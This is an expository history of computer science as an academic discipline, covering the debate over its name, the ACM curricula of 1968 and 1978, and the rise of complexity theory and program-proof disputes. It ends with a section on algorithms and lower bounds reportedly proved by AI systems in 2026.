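Brooks thought that calling the field a science did harm. He saw the name as an attempt to borrow the natural scientists' prestige. He also thought it encouraged people to publish endless new languages and algorithms as though novelty were an achievement, when a tool is only as good as what its users can do with it. In his view, researchers forgot about users and worked on neat abstractions of their problems, and talented students followed them. But Brooks gave little evidence that the name was to blame. Researchers in a department of computer engineering would also have had to publish something new to get tenure.

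Unlike Brooks, who accepted the word "computer", Gerald Sussman of MIT objected to both words in "computer science". In the National Research Council's *Personal Statements of Passion About Computer Science Research* (2004), he wrote that the field is not a science and that its ultimate significance has little to do with computers. He thought it gave people a precise way to express how to do things, as mathematics lets them express what is true.

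By then the participants were using "science" in several senses. Hamming meant the study of what is possible, Newell and Simon meant learning from observation, and Brooks took his definition from Webster's dictionary, which stresses facts and general laws. The proof that sorting 1,000 names can take 8,530 comparisons is science in Hamming's sense but not in Newell and Simon's, because nobody learned it by observation. Tedre argues in *Computing as a Science* that much of the debate is misguided because people were unsure what they meant by both "science" and "computing".

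Brooks had a better version of the old objection that computing studies artificial things. Physicists can tolerate great complexity because they trust that a consistent law underlies it. The designer of an operating system can't assume this, because many people have imposed its requirements independently and for their own reasons. Some of what a computer scientist has to explain may have no deeper explanation than the choices those people made.

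Still, some of the work in Brooks's own laboratory looks rather like science. Brooks (1977), in *The Computer "Scientist" as Toolsmith*, described an experiment in which T. S. Prokop asked 22 working inventory managers to choose among twelve policies as simulated monthly results came in. Each manager did the task once with printed tables and graphs and once with the same material on an interactive screen. With the screen they took an average of 52 minutes to decide instead of 82, and needed about nine months of results instead of eleven, both statistically significant differences. By Brooks's test this was engineering, because his group wanted to build better displays. The same experiment would have been science if a psychologist had run it to learn how people make decisions.

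## Curriculum 68 and the standard degree

Universities that wanted to give degrees in computing had to decide which courses students should take, even while professors disagreed about whether it was a science. The ACM's education committee set up a subcommittee on the question in 1962, the year Purdue opened its department. At first the group mostly organised panel discussions at computer conferences. It became a separate committee in 1964, published a preliminary report in September 1965, and published its full recommendations, known as Curriculum 68, in March 1968.

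ACM (1983) later reprinted these recommendations, along with some of the letters they provoked. Three of the committee's twelve members, including the chairman, William Atchison, worked at the University of Maryland. Samuel Conte came from Purdue and Edward McCluskey from Stanford, and others came from Texas, Utah, Kentucky, Toronto and UCLA. No members came from Carnegie, MIT or Berkeley, though people from all three gave advice, as did Forsythe, Hamming and Knuth. A National Science Foundation grant, awarded in July 1965, paid for most of the work on the final version.

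### From sixteen courses to twenty-two

The 1965 report compared the way computer science deals with information to the way physics deals with energy. According to Hemmendinger's *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines for Undergraduate CS Education*, the report listed sixteen courses and required five. The required courses covered algorithms, computer organisation, information structures, programming languages with their compilers, and numerical calculus. Students would also take five mathematics courses.

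The committee then collected criticism for two years. It kept eleven of the sixteen courses in some form, split two others into two courses each, and dropped three that it thought belonged to neighbouring disciplines. It also added seven new courses, for a total of twenty-two.

By 1968 the committee felt less need to justify the discipline. It wrote that people now argued more about what to call the field and what it should include than about whether it existed. It cited the letter by Newell, Perlis and Simon and chose the name "computer science", though it accepted that other names might do as well.

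To settle what to include, the committee drew up a map of the subject in three parts:

- *Information structures and processes* covered ways of representing data, programming languages, and mathematical models of computation.
- *Information processing systems* covered the design of computers, compilers, operating systems and special equipment.
- *Methodologies* covered ten broad kinds of application, including numerical mathematics, file management, graphics, artificial intelligence and teaching by computer.

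The committee also listed related subjects in mathematics, physics and engineering, which other departments would normally help to teach. It divided some existing fields between computer science and these disciplines. For example, it assigned numerical algorithms and their errors to computer science, as one of its seventeen subjects, and "theoretical numerical analysis" to mathematics. The committee left out the social effects of computers, which it considered important but not mainly the responsibility of computer scientists.

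Curriculum 68 did not explain what connected its three divisions of computer science, and the third was more or less a list of what people did with computers. But a department could use the divisions to plan courses and choose whom to hire without first agreeing on a definition of the field.

### The required path

Of the twenty-two courses, four were basic, nine intermediate and nine advanced. A student had to take all four basic courses, the first four intermediate ones, and at least two of the other five intermediate ones. Most courses were three semester hours, and the requirement came to 30 of the roughly 124 hours in a whole degree. Another 18 hours were in mathematics.

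Mathematics courses varied widely between universities, so the ACM committee specified them using descriptions from the Committee on the Undergraduate Program in Mathematics (CUPM). CUPM was part of the Mathematical Association of America and had published a general college curriculum in 1965. In 1964 it had also issued recommendations for students going into computing work, and in 1971 it published a programme in computational mathematics.

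The committee gave several examples of how a student could fit everything in. This one suits somebody interested in numerical work:

| Semester | Computer science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to computing | Introductory calculus |
| 2 | Computers and programming | Mathematical analysis I |
| 3 | Discrete structures | Linear algebra |
| 4 | Numerical calculus | Mathematical analysis II |
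| 5 | Data structures | Probability |
| 6 | Programming languages | Advanced multivariate calculus |
| 7 | Computer organisation, numerical analysis I | |
| 8 | Systems programming, numerical analysis II | |

In the first course, students learned one programming language well enough to work on substantial problems, and teachers were to distinguish clearly between an algorithm and a program that carries it out. The second course introduced the machine's own instructions. Data structures, programming languages and computer organisation each required the second course and the course in discrete structures. Students needed all three before taking systems programming, which dealt with how a computer serves many users and programs at once.

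The formula 2 + 3 × 4 shows how these courses fitted together. In discrete structures, a student could describe it as a tree, with the plus sign at the top, the 2 on one branch, and the multiplication of 3 and 4 on the other. The data structures course covered how to store such a tree in memory. In programming languages, students learned to write the formula as 2 3 4 × +, which a machine can work through from left to right. The machine stores the three numbers in order, multiplies the last two to get 12, and adds the 2 to get 14. Computer organisation covered the circuits that add and multiply. A student who took the optional compilers course could then write a program that translates such formulas into machine instructions.

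The committee wrote that programming skill was "by no means the main purpose" of the degree, though it was an important by-product. It still wanted every student to do a realistic programming project, perhaps in a summer job or at the computing centre.

### Mathematics and hardware courses of its own

The committee singled out two of the new courses, discrete structures and computer organisation, as notable. Both made computer scientists less dependent on the departments they were leaving.

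Discrete mathematics deals with separate objects, such as the members of a set or the points in a network, whereas calculus deals with quantities that change smoothly. The course covered sets, graphs, logic and algebraic structures, including the semigroups that Forsythe had once tabulated in Los Angeles. A student who wants to store a tree in memory needs these ideas much more than differential equations. The 1965 report had included some of these topics in an optional course on logic. Moving them into a required basic course let computer scientists teach them early, in the form they needed and with applications from their own field.

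The committee treated numerical calculus similarly. It warned that many elementary numerical analysis courses in mathematics departments were no substitute for the numerical calculus course, because students were supposed to practise programming as they learned the methods. That requirement gave computer science departments a reason to teach the course themselves, though mathematicians might reasonably have objected that this was a difference in teaching style.

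The computer organisation course gave computer science its own treatment of hardware, as the discrete structures course did for mathematics. It covered circuits, storage, arithmetic and control, but its only prerequisites were the second programming course and discrete structures. Unlike the engineering programmes at MIT and Berkeley, the ACM degree required no physics or electronics, so its graduates would have been less able to design a computer's electronics. The committee left room for cooperation with engineers, who often taught switching theory already.

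This independence was limited because the six remaining mathematics courses were ordinary ones from CUPM's list, mostly calculus or analysis. Students in a department that followed Curriculum 68 still did more than a third of their required technical work in the mathematics department.

### Advice for deans

The committee also advised that a university giving degrees in computer science should have an independent academic unit to handle appointments, promotions, courses, budgets and space. Purdue's computer scientists were still acquiring some of these powers at the time. The committee thought a programme needed the equivalent of about five full-time teachers, who should consider themselves computer scientists, whatever they had studied. It also wanted students to have regular access to a computer that cost at least $20,000 a month to run. It warned that if a university did not give computing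 a proper place, courses would appear in several departments, as had happened with statistics.

Dziallas and Fincher (2015), in *ACM Curriculum Reports*, describe a curriculum as a "weapon" that heads of departments could use to argue for money or new programmes. Their main evidence comes from Peter Denning, who was talking about the 1989 report on computing as a discipline. The only contributor to Curriculum 68 in their study, Werner Rheinboldt of Maryland, recalled that choosing what to teach had soon become a major concern. There is less direct evidence that anyone used Curriculum 68 this way, but its advice on posts and budgets would have been useful in such arguments.

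### How many programmes there were

One of the committee's members, John Hamblen, had surveyed American colleges for the Southern Regional Education Board. ACM (1981) reprinted the committee's summary of the results, which gave the number of degree programmes in 1964–65 and the number that colleges expected to have in 1968–69:

| Name of programme | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|
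| Computer science | 11 → 92 | 17 → 76 | 12 → 38 |
| Data processing | 6 → 15 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| Information science | 2 → 4 | 12 → 17 | 4 → 13 |
| Similar programmes under other names | 25 → 40 | 29 → 40 | 21 → 28 |

In 1964–65 a quarter of the bachelor's programmes were in "computer science". Colleges expected the figure to be about 60% four years later, so the name was becoming more popular even before the committee endorsed it. But the later figure is based on plans, and the committee suggested that some might not be carried out.

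The numbers also don't measure quality. *Using computers in higher education*, a review of a survey published in December 1970, found that nearly half of the two-year and bachelor's programmes in computing in 1966–67 lacked quality in their hardware or courses. The committee had warned universities not to start bachelor's degrees too soon, because large numbers of students needing the required courses could lower standards just when the field needed high ones. Some people opposed such degrees altogether because they thought students would specialise too narrowly and would do better to take a degree in an established subject and study some computing alongside it.

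### What departments actually taught

In 1971 Gerald Engel surveyed 26 institutions that offered doctorates in computer or information science to find out how much of Curriculum 68 they had implemented. According to Hemmendinger's summary, between 22 and 25 of them taught each of the eight required courses or a similar one, though sometimes in another department. At a few, for example, the mathematics department taught discrete structures. The least common courses included graphics, simulation and information retrieval.

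Only 14 of the 26 had an undergraduate programme. All 14 offered the first course to undergraduates, and 12 offered the second. Only 10 offered programming languages, and between seven and nine offered each of the other five. Most of the optional courses were available to undergraduates at just one or two places. Hemmendinger suggests that teachers may not yet have considered much of the material suitable for undergraduates. The committee's most detailed recommendations, however, were for a bachelor's degree.

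Engel's survey is good evidence that doctoral departments agreed on the main courses, but weaker evidence that the committee caused the agreement. The committee took many of the courses from existing programmes, including Purdue's, which Rice and Rosen found very similar to Curriculum 68 except that it required more theory. The survey also left out the colleges that had no doctoral programme and probably needed the most help. But when Illinois Tech created a computer science department in 1971, its 35 courses conformed to Curriculum 68, according to the university's *The 1960s*. Gupta (2004), in *Computer Science Curriculum Developments in the USA in the 1960s*, calls the curriculum very influential among academics who were struggling to start or support a programme.

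### The missing business students

The committee's degree prepared people best for a minority of computing jobs. Raymond Wishner of American University complained in a letter to the ACM that the courses suited physical scientists and engineers and neglected people who designed business systems. He compared the committee to economics departments, which in his view trained theorists who knew little about how firms and governments worked. He wanted undergraduates to spend six credit hours studying existing computer systems. He warned that if computer scientists did not teach this material, practical people would put it in other departments.

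The trade magazine *Datamation* made a similar complaint more politely. It said that the committee might be entirely right, but that "freezing out" the business student seemed somewhat arbitrary.

The committee made some provision for business computing, including an advanced course on large information systems and suggested electives for students interested in data processing. But it expected most business programmers to study business and pick up some computer science along the way, and another ACM committee was starting work on computing for managers. This division of labour made sense to anyone who thought the hard part of writing a payroll program was understanding payrolls, but it also meant that computer science departments lost a great many potential students.

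Wishner's prediction came true. In 1977 J. F. Nunamaker, who chaired the committee on computing for managers, reported that business and management colleges had 64 of the bachelor's programmes in information systems, while computer science departments had eight. At master's level the figures were 35 and 12. Nunamaker did not think this was a mistake, as long as the two groups worked together.

### Curriculum 78

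The ACM committee started to reconsider its model in 1974 and published a new one, Curriculum 78, in March 1979. The new core again had eight courses, numbered CS 1 to CS 8. The first two were on programming, and another was on processing files, which was very important in business. The rest covered computer systems, hardware, operating systems, data structures and programming languages. Curriculum 78 also included an optional course on computers and society, which the 1968 committee had left to others.

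The aims had also changed, and the first was now that graduates should be able to write, "in a reasonable amount of time", programs that worked and that other people could read. Employers had been asking for this, and Hamming had complained in 1968 that graduates could not do it.

Mathematics became much less important. The computer science requirement rose from 30 hours to 36, while the mathematics requirement fell from 18 to 15. Discrete structures became a more advanced mathematics course, and only one computer science course, on the theory of abstract machines, depended on it. Students could finish the core without taking any college mathematics.

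Anthony Ralston of the State University of New York at Buffalo and Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon attacked the new model in February 1980. They thought it encouraged outsiders to believe that "Computer Science = Programming". By their count, which included discrete structures and numerical calculus, required mathematics courses had dropped from eight to five. They were more concerned that computer science teachers could no longer assume that students knew any mathematics. If a student might reach the course on data structures and algorithms without having learned to write a proof, the teacher could not use proofs to show that an algorithm worked.

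Ralston and Shaw also opposed a return to the 1968 curriculum, because they thought both committees had chosen the wrong mathematics, nearly all of it calculus. They proposed a two-year sequence in discrete mathematics, taught alongside the first computer science courses, preferably but not necessarily by mathematicians. They thought calculus could wait until the third year and that one semester of it might be enough. They argued that the principles behind programming skills would outlast the skills themselves, which would soon be out of date.

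Julius Archibald of Plattsburgh, New York, replied that most undergraduates were going into industry and that employers had found graduates of the 1968 programmes of little use. He argued that students also needed to learn to communicate and to apply what they knew, so some theory would have to be cut from the four-year degree. Ralston and Shaw answered that mathematics was a practical tool for working programmers. They also claimed that many industrial leaders valued it and were teaching the fundamentals in their own training programmes.

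Neither side had much data. The most specific evidence came from Richard Fairley of Colorado State University, who had noticed that only one of his department's seven areas of graduate study, numerical methods, needed a strong background in calculus. He also had to spend a month of his formal languages course reviewing discrete structures and algebra. This supports Ralston and Shaw's choice of mathematics, at least for students who went on to graduate work. It doesn't show how much of that mathematics a business programmer would use, which was Archibald's point.

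Curriculum 78 was popular all the same. One contributor to the ACM's 2001 guidelines told Dziallas and Fincher that it had the most impact of all the models, because there were so few departments for Curriculum 68 to influence when it came out. But a contributor to the 1991 guidelines said many people thought the committee had just written down what large universities were already doing. Both may be right, since a model close to existing practice is easy to adopt. Many universities still use its name, CS1, for their first programming course.

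### The guidelines since then

Later committees tried to correct the impression that computing was just programming. The 1991 guidelines, the first that the ACM wrote jointly with the IEEE Computer Society, replaced the fixed list of courses with 56 small units that each department could combine in its own way. Departments found this less useful than finished courses. Of about 150 departments surveyed for the 2001 guidelines, many were still using the courses from Curriculum 78. The 2001 guidelines offered more detailed course plans and put discrete structures back into the core, where it had been in 1968.

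About once a decade, the societies choose chairs and form committees to revise the guidelines. The committees post drafts online and present them at conferences for comment. Before the 2013 edition, the committee asked heads of departments how they had used the previous editions. The most common answer was that they had used them as guidance, and few had ignored them or adopted everything.

The latest edition is ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has its own members on the steering committee. ACM's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024) describes a knowledge model and a competency model, which must be consistent with each other. The knowledge model sets out what to teach, and the competency model covers what graduates should be able to do with that knowledge. Experts contributed articles on teaching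 practice, and the edition is available online and in print. Each department can decide how much of it to adopt.

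## Theoretical computer science and the respect of mathematicians

Computing had had theorems of its own for about twenty years when Ralston and Shaw complained in 1980 that students might never learn to write a proof. These theorems belonged to theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what can be computed and how much time and memory that takes. A mathematician who thought of programming as a mere technique could still check the proof of one of these theorems and decide whether the theorem was any good. Knuth's friend wanted more of them, 1,000 deep ones in all, before recognising the field.

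### Finite automata

The standard mathematical model of a computer was the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape that never runs out. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott thought the model was unrealistic, because nobody can say in advance how much tape even a simple calculation will need. They did most of their work on a more limited model at IBM's research centre in the summer of 1957, and both then took posts in mathematics departments.

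In their 1959 paper *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott defined a finite automaton as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It starts in one of them and reads a string of symbols from left to right. After each symbol, it looks up its next state in a table. It accepts the string if it ends in a state the designer has marked as final. The definition does not depend on whether the machine contains wires, tubes or relays.

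They also considered automata with choices, which they called nondeterministic. The table of such a machine can list several next states for the same symbol, or none. The machine accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices leads to a final state, so acceptance does not depend on chance.

Suppose an automaton has to accept the strings of 0s and 1s whose second-to-last symbol is 1, such as 0110 but not 0101. The difficulty is that a machine reading from left to right has no sign that a symbol is the second-to-last until the string ends. With choices, three states are enough:

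- In A, the starting state, the machine stays in A whatever it reads, but on a 1 it can move to B instead.
- From B, it moves to C on either symbol.
- C is final and has no moves out of it.

If the machine moves to B on the second-to-last symbol, it finishes in C. If it moves earlier, it gets stuck in C with symbols left to read, and if it moves later or not at all, it finishes in A or B.

No ordinary machine can follow every choice at once, but it can keep track of which states the machine with choices might have reached. This is the subset construction:

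| States it might be in | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, B | No |
| A, B | A, C | A, B, C | No |
| A, C | A | A, B | Yes |
| A, B, C | A, C | A, B, C | Yes |

Each row becomes one state of an ordinary automaton, so the automaton has four states. Given the input 0110, it starts in the first row, moves to the first, second, fourth and third rows in turn, and accepts.

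The construction works for every finite automaton with choices, so choices never allow these machines to accept anything new, but they can greatly reduce the number of states needed. To accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s whose *n*th symbol from the end is 1, a machine with choices needs *n* + 1 states and an ordinary one needs 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For *n* = 20, that is 21 states compared with 1,048,576. The ordinary machine needs so many because each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of length *n* must leave it in a different state. Any two of these strings differ at some position, and adding the same symbols to the end of both can make that position *n*th from the end. The machine must then accept one and reject the other, which it couldn't do if both original strings had left it in the same state.

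Rabin and Scott credited the general version of this test to the mathematician Anil Nerode. They also considered how to find out whether an unfamiliar automaton accepts any strings at all. They proved that it is enough to try every string whose length is less than the automaton's number of states.

These results were neat, and compiler writers later used the same ideas to build the part of a compiler that picks out names and numbers in a program's text. The exponential growth is the kind of regularity that was missing from the 1967 letter by Newell, Perlis and Simon.

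### More time allows more

Finite automata are too weak to represent most computing. Rabin and Scott showed that none can accept exactly the strings with equal numbers of 0s on either side of a single 1, because that would require counting without limit. To measure how much computation harder tasks require, researchers went back to Turing machines and counted their steps. According to Cook, Rabin was one of the first to ask, in 1960, what it means for one function to be more difficult to compute than another.

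Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns gave the most influential early answer while working for General Electric. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), they considered machines with several tapes that print an endless sequence of binary digits. They put a sequence in the class for *T* if some machine can print the first *n* digits within *T*(*n*) steps. They then proved that making every machine twice as fast, or a thousand times as fast, leaves the classes unchanged, so faster computers would not make the theory obsolete.

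Their main result was that enough extra time always makes new sequences computable. For ordinary time limits such as powers of *n*, some sequence is computable in time *U* but not in time *T* whenever

*T*(*n*)<sup>2</sup> / *U*(*n*) → 0

as *n* grows. If *T* is *n*<sup>2</sup> and *U* is *n*<sup>5</sup>, for example, the ratio is 1/*n*, so the longer limit allows more.

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor had used in the nineteenth century to show that nobody can list all the real numbers. Hartmanis and Stearns listed the machines that keep to the limit *T*. They then designed a machine that simulates machine 1 until that machine produces a certain digit, and prints the opposite digit at the same place in its own sequence. It does the same with machine 2 at a later place, then with machine 3, and so on. Its sequence differs from that of every machine on the list,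 so no machine limited to *T* can print it.

The new machine needs more time because it has a fixed number of tapes but must simulate the machines on the list, which can have any number. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that this simulation at most squares the time, hence the *T*<sup>2</sup>. Stearns and Fred Hennie soon found a faster simulation.

Computational Complexity (2015), a blog about the field, credits the paper with laying the foundation for virtually every later paper on complexity and algorithms. This is an insider's praise, but only slightly exaggerated. On 31 December 1962, after the main breakthroughs, Hartmanis wrote in his logbook, "This was a good year." In 1965 he became the first head of Cornell's computer science department.

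The theorem's obvious limitation was that Hartmanis and Stearns had constructed their sequence to be hard to compute, and nobody needed to compute it for any other purpose.

### Satisfiability and cliques

Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, connected this theory to problems that people did want to solve. One of them was satisfiability. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

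and ask whether some choice of true and false for the three letters makes it true. There are only eight choices, but a formula with 300 letters has 2<sup>300</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking a proposed answer is easy even then.

Theorists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time or, equivalently, that a Turing machine with choices can solve in polynomial time. Rabin and Scott had found that a finite automaton with choices can need far fewer states than one without. The P versus NP question is whether a Turing machine with choices can solve some problems in polynomial time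 that an ordinary computer cannot.

Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved that a fast method for satisfiability would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. He showed how to write a formula that describes a successful run of any nondeterministic machine on any input. One variable might stand for "square 5 contains a 1 at step 9", and others for the machine's state and the position of its reading head. Parts of the formula require the head to be in one place at a time, the input to be on the tape at the start, each step to follow the machine's table, and the machine to accept at the end. Some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula exactly when a successful run exists. A machine that runs for *T* steps can reach at most *T* squares, so the formula is short enough to write down in polynomial time.

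*A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012) gives equal credit to Leonid Levin, who introduced the same concept independently. Neither Cook nor Levin proved that satisfiability is hard. Cook noted that the diagonal argument apparently could not be adapted to prove this, and thought the question deserved considerable effort.

Richard Karp of Berkeley then showed how widely Cook's result applied. He had spent the 1960s on practical problems such as designing circuits, balancing assembly lines, and finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman. In an introduction to his 1972 paper *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (2010) recalled that when he read Cook's paper, he saw at once that many familiar problems were likely to be as general as satisfiability. He proved this using reductions, which turn any example of one problem into an example of another.

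A clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else. The formula above becomes a clique problem if its six terms are treated as guests at a party: A and B from the first bracket, "not A" and C from the second, and "not B" and "not C" from the third. Two guests know each other if they come from different brackets and don't contradict each other, so A knows C but doesn't know "not A". A clique of three must contain one guest from each bracket, and no two of them can contradict each other, so making all three terms true makes the formula true. A, C and "not B" form such a clique, so setting A and C true and B false satisfies the formula.

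For a formula with 300 brackets, one would look for a clique of 300 guests. Cook's paper already contained a very similar construction. Drawing up the guest list and the acquaintances takes little time, so a fast way to find cliques would also be a fast way to satisfy formulas and, by Cook's theorem, to solve every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete, and Karp's list had 21 of them. Computational Complexity (2005) said that Cook had made P versus NP interesting to logicians, and that "Karp made the question important to everyone else."

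Karp found most of his reductions easily, but he could not classify three problems: linear programming, testing whether two networks have the same structure, and testing whether a number is prime. Others later found polynomial-time methods for linear programming and testing primes. His failures were a good sign, because a classification that labelled every hard-looking problem NP-complete would have been useless.

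### The theorists' meetings

Theorists also needed somewhere to present this work, and they used an annual symposium on switching circuit theory and logical design that engineers had started in 1960. Hartmanis and Stearns spoke about the complexity of sequences at its fifth meeting, in Princeton in November 1964. The *Journal of the ACM Bibliography* lists the ninth meeting, in 1968, under a new name, the Symposium on Switching and Automata Theory. Its programme included a paper on how often a Turing machine must reverse its tape. In 1975 the organisers removed the last reference to circuits from the title and renamed it the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS).

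The ACM started a second annual meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), in 1969. Cook presented his theorem at the third STOC. The two meetings gave theorists a regular audience of people who could judge their proofs and also cared about computers, so a paper on tape reversals did not have to interest a geometer or an engineer designing circuits.

Theoretical computer science used mathematicians' standards of proof, but many of its questions came from outside mathematics, so it was not simply a branch of mathematics that moved away. The FOCS conference grew out of circuit design, IBM and General Electric paid for some of the most important early work, and Karp's problems came partly from factories.

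### Whether mathematicians were impressed

In an April 1970 memorandum that Knuth later published, Forsythe wrote that there was "very little evidence" that mathematicians were taking any interest in the important questions of the mathematical theory of computation, such as speed, optimality, data structures, storage requirements and proofs of correctness. He thought the core of computer science might merge into discrete mathematics if mathematicians became interested, and that otherwise computer scientists might take over discrete mathematics themselves.

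Forsythe had spent ten years arguing that computing needed its own departments, so he had a reason to notice mathematicians' indifference. Yet the American Mathematical Society had published Hartmanis and Stearns's paper in its *Transactions*. *On the minimum computation time of functions* (Cook and Aanderaa, 1969) appeared in the same journal a year before Forsythe's memorandum. But mathematicians can judge a theorem correct and interesting without wanting to hire someone who works on such theorems. Cook was then teaching in Berkeley's mathematics department, and he left in 1970 because it would not give him tenure. In a speech at a Berkeley anniversary decades later, Karp called it an "everlasting shame" that the mathematicians had not been persuaded to keep him.

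The mathematicians could not have known what Cook would prove the following year. Still, his case is better evidence than a journal's contents, because granting a permanent post is a much larger commitment than printing a few pages. The case supports Forsythe's remark, at least for one leading department.

Attitudes had changed by the 1980s. The International Mathematical Union created the Nevanlinna Prize for mathematical work in the information sciences and first awarded it in 1982 to Robert Tarjan, who designed algorithms. The Union presents it at the same congress as the Fields Medals, the best-known awards in mathematics. The prize, now called the Abacus Medal, was a mixed compliment because it honoured theorists in a separate category.

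In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute treated P versus NP as equal to six other problems when it named seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from the time that anyone who proved P equals NP would win all $7 million by using the result to solve the other six.

The strongest evidence that mathematicians respect theoretical computer science is the 2021 Abel Prize, which the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters awards for a life's work in mathematics. It went to László Lovász and Avi Wigderson for work in theoretical computer science and discrete mathematics, and the Academy credited them with helping to shape both into "central fields of modern mathematics". Fifty years earlier, Forsythe had wondered whether mathematics or computer science would absorb discrete mathematics. By 2021 both had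 a good claim to it.

Mathematicians came to respect the theory, but too late to explain why the departments were created. Purdue, Stanford and Carnegie all had departments before Cook's theorem, and Forsythe had won his argument at Stanford five years before he complained of indifference. Theory probably helped more after that. It gave a new department examinable material that would not go out of date with the next machine, and results that a sceptical colleague in mathematics could check. Computer scientists rewarded it generously, giving the Turing Award to Rabin, Scott, Cook, Karp, Hartmanis and Stearns.

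### Worst cases and working programs

The emphasis on theorems also had drawbacks for the field. Purdue's examinations had already put systems students at a disadvantage by favoring people closer to mathematics, and a computer science department could repeat the mistake by treating proofs as its best work. Some engineers had no patience with theory. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories told a conference in 1967 that he recommended "the belly button" to anyone who merely wanted to contemplate the abstract, and that computers were worth thinking about only because they were useful.

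A more serious problem is that the theorems usually describe the worst case. Proving that a scheduling problem is NP-complete suggests that no fast method solves every example of it exactly, but a factory needs a good schedule only for its own orders. Karp noticed that simple rules of thumb often came very close to the best answer. In the mid-1970s he tried to explain this by analysing how they performed on randomly generated examples. The analysis succeeded mathematically, but he could not show that his random examples resembled real ones, and the approach attracted limited interest. In 2010 he still called the success of many such methods a mystery.

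The gap between theory and practice remains wide. In 2026 an algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for satisfiability must be. Lance Fortnow, a theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, predicted that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the method that practical satisfiability programs already use.

### The dispute over program proofs

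The attempt to make programming itself mathematical caused the fiercest argument. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving that a program does what its author intended, and two years later Tony Hoare turned it into a set of axioms. The programmer attaches statements to points in the program and proves that each follows from the ones before. For example, if *x* is at least 0 before the program adds 1 to it, then *x* is at least 1 afterwards. A proof for a real program takes a great many steps like this, nearly all of them as tedious.

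In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the project of proving programs correct. Perlis had once run Carnegie's mathematics department, so he was no outsider to mathematics. Their main claim was that a proof alone does not convince mathematicians that a theorem is true. Mathematicians explain the proof to each other, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, and they come to trust the theorems that survive. They described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had produced supposed proofs of contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's.

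De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would read a proof about a payroll program, discuss it over coffee or use it to prove anything else. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would also have to state exactly what the program should do, and for a large system this specification might be as long and as full of errors as the code. Every change to the program would require more proof.

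Edsger Dijkstra had already called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He thought programmers should develop a program and its proof together, so that the need for a proof would keep the program simple. This answer is convincing for a short algorithm, but less so for a payroll system whose rules come from tax law and union agreements. Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a general election does not decide which. He was right, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were asking how people come to know that it follows.

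The best reply is that a machine can check 20,000 dull lines without the lapses of attention a human reader would have. There is now some evidence that this works. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof for most of its stages, and they found errors in it only in parts the proof did not cover. A compiler is a favourable case, because its purpose is unusually easy to state precisely. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to dismiss long proofs that nobody reads, but their argument about specifications was much stronger.

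### Theorems found by AI in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to settle the field's central questions. One was how fast a computer can calculate a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. In 2019 a method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers matched that speed, which was widely believed to be the limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that are slightly faster than *n* log *n* for both tasks.

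The answer for the Fourier transform came seven weeks later. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported OpenAI's proof that the number of basic linear operations it needs is about

*n* × √(log *n*)

and that no method of this kind can do substantially better. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the count falls from roughly 20 million to 4.5 million if one ignores constant factors. Those factors may be large enough to cancel the saving in practice. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>9/4</sup> steps. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had often heard colleagues say with great confidence that the true exponent was 2.

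Aaronson was more surprised by the limits than by the algorithms. Proving a limit requires ruling out every possible method, whereas finding a faster method requires only one good idea. Theorists had made little progress on proving limits since Cook's paper. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a limit that Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant remains easy to calculate for large tables. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

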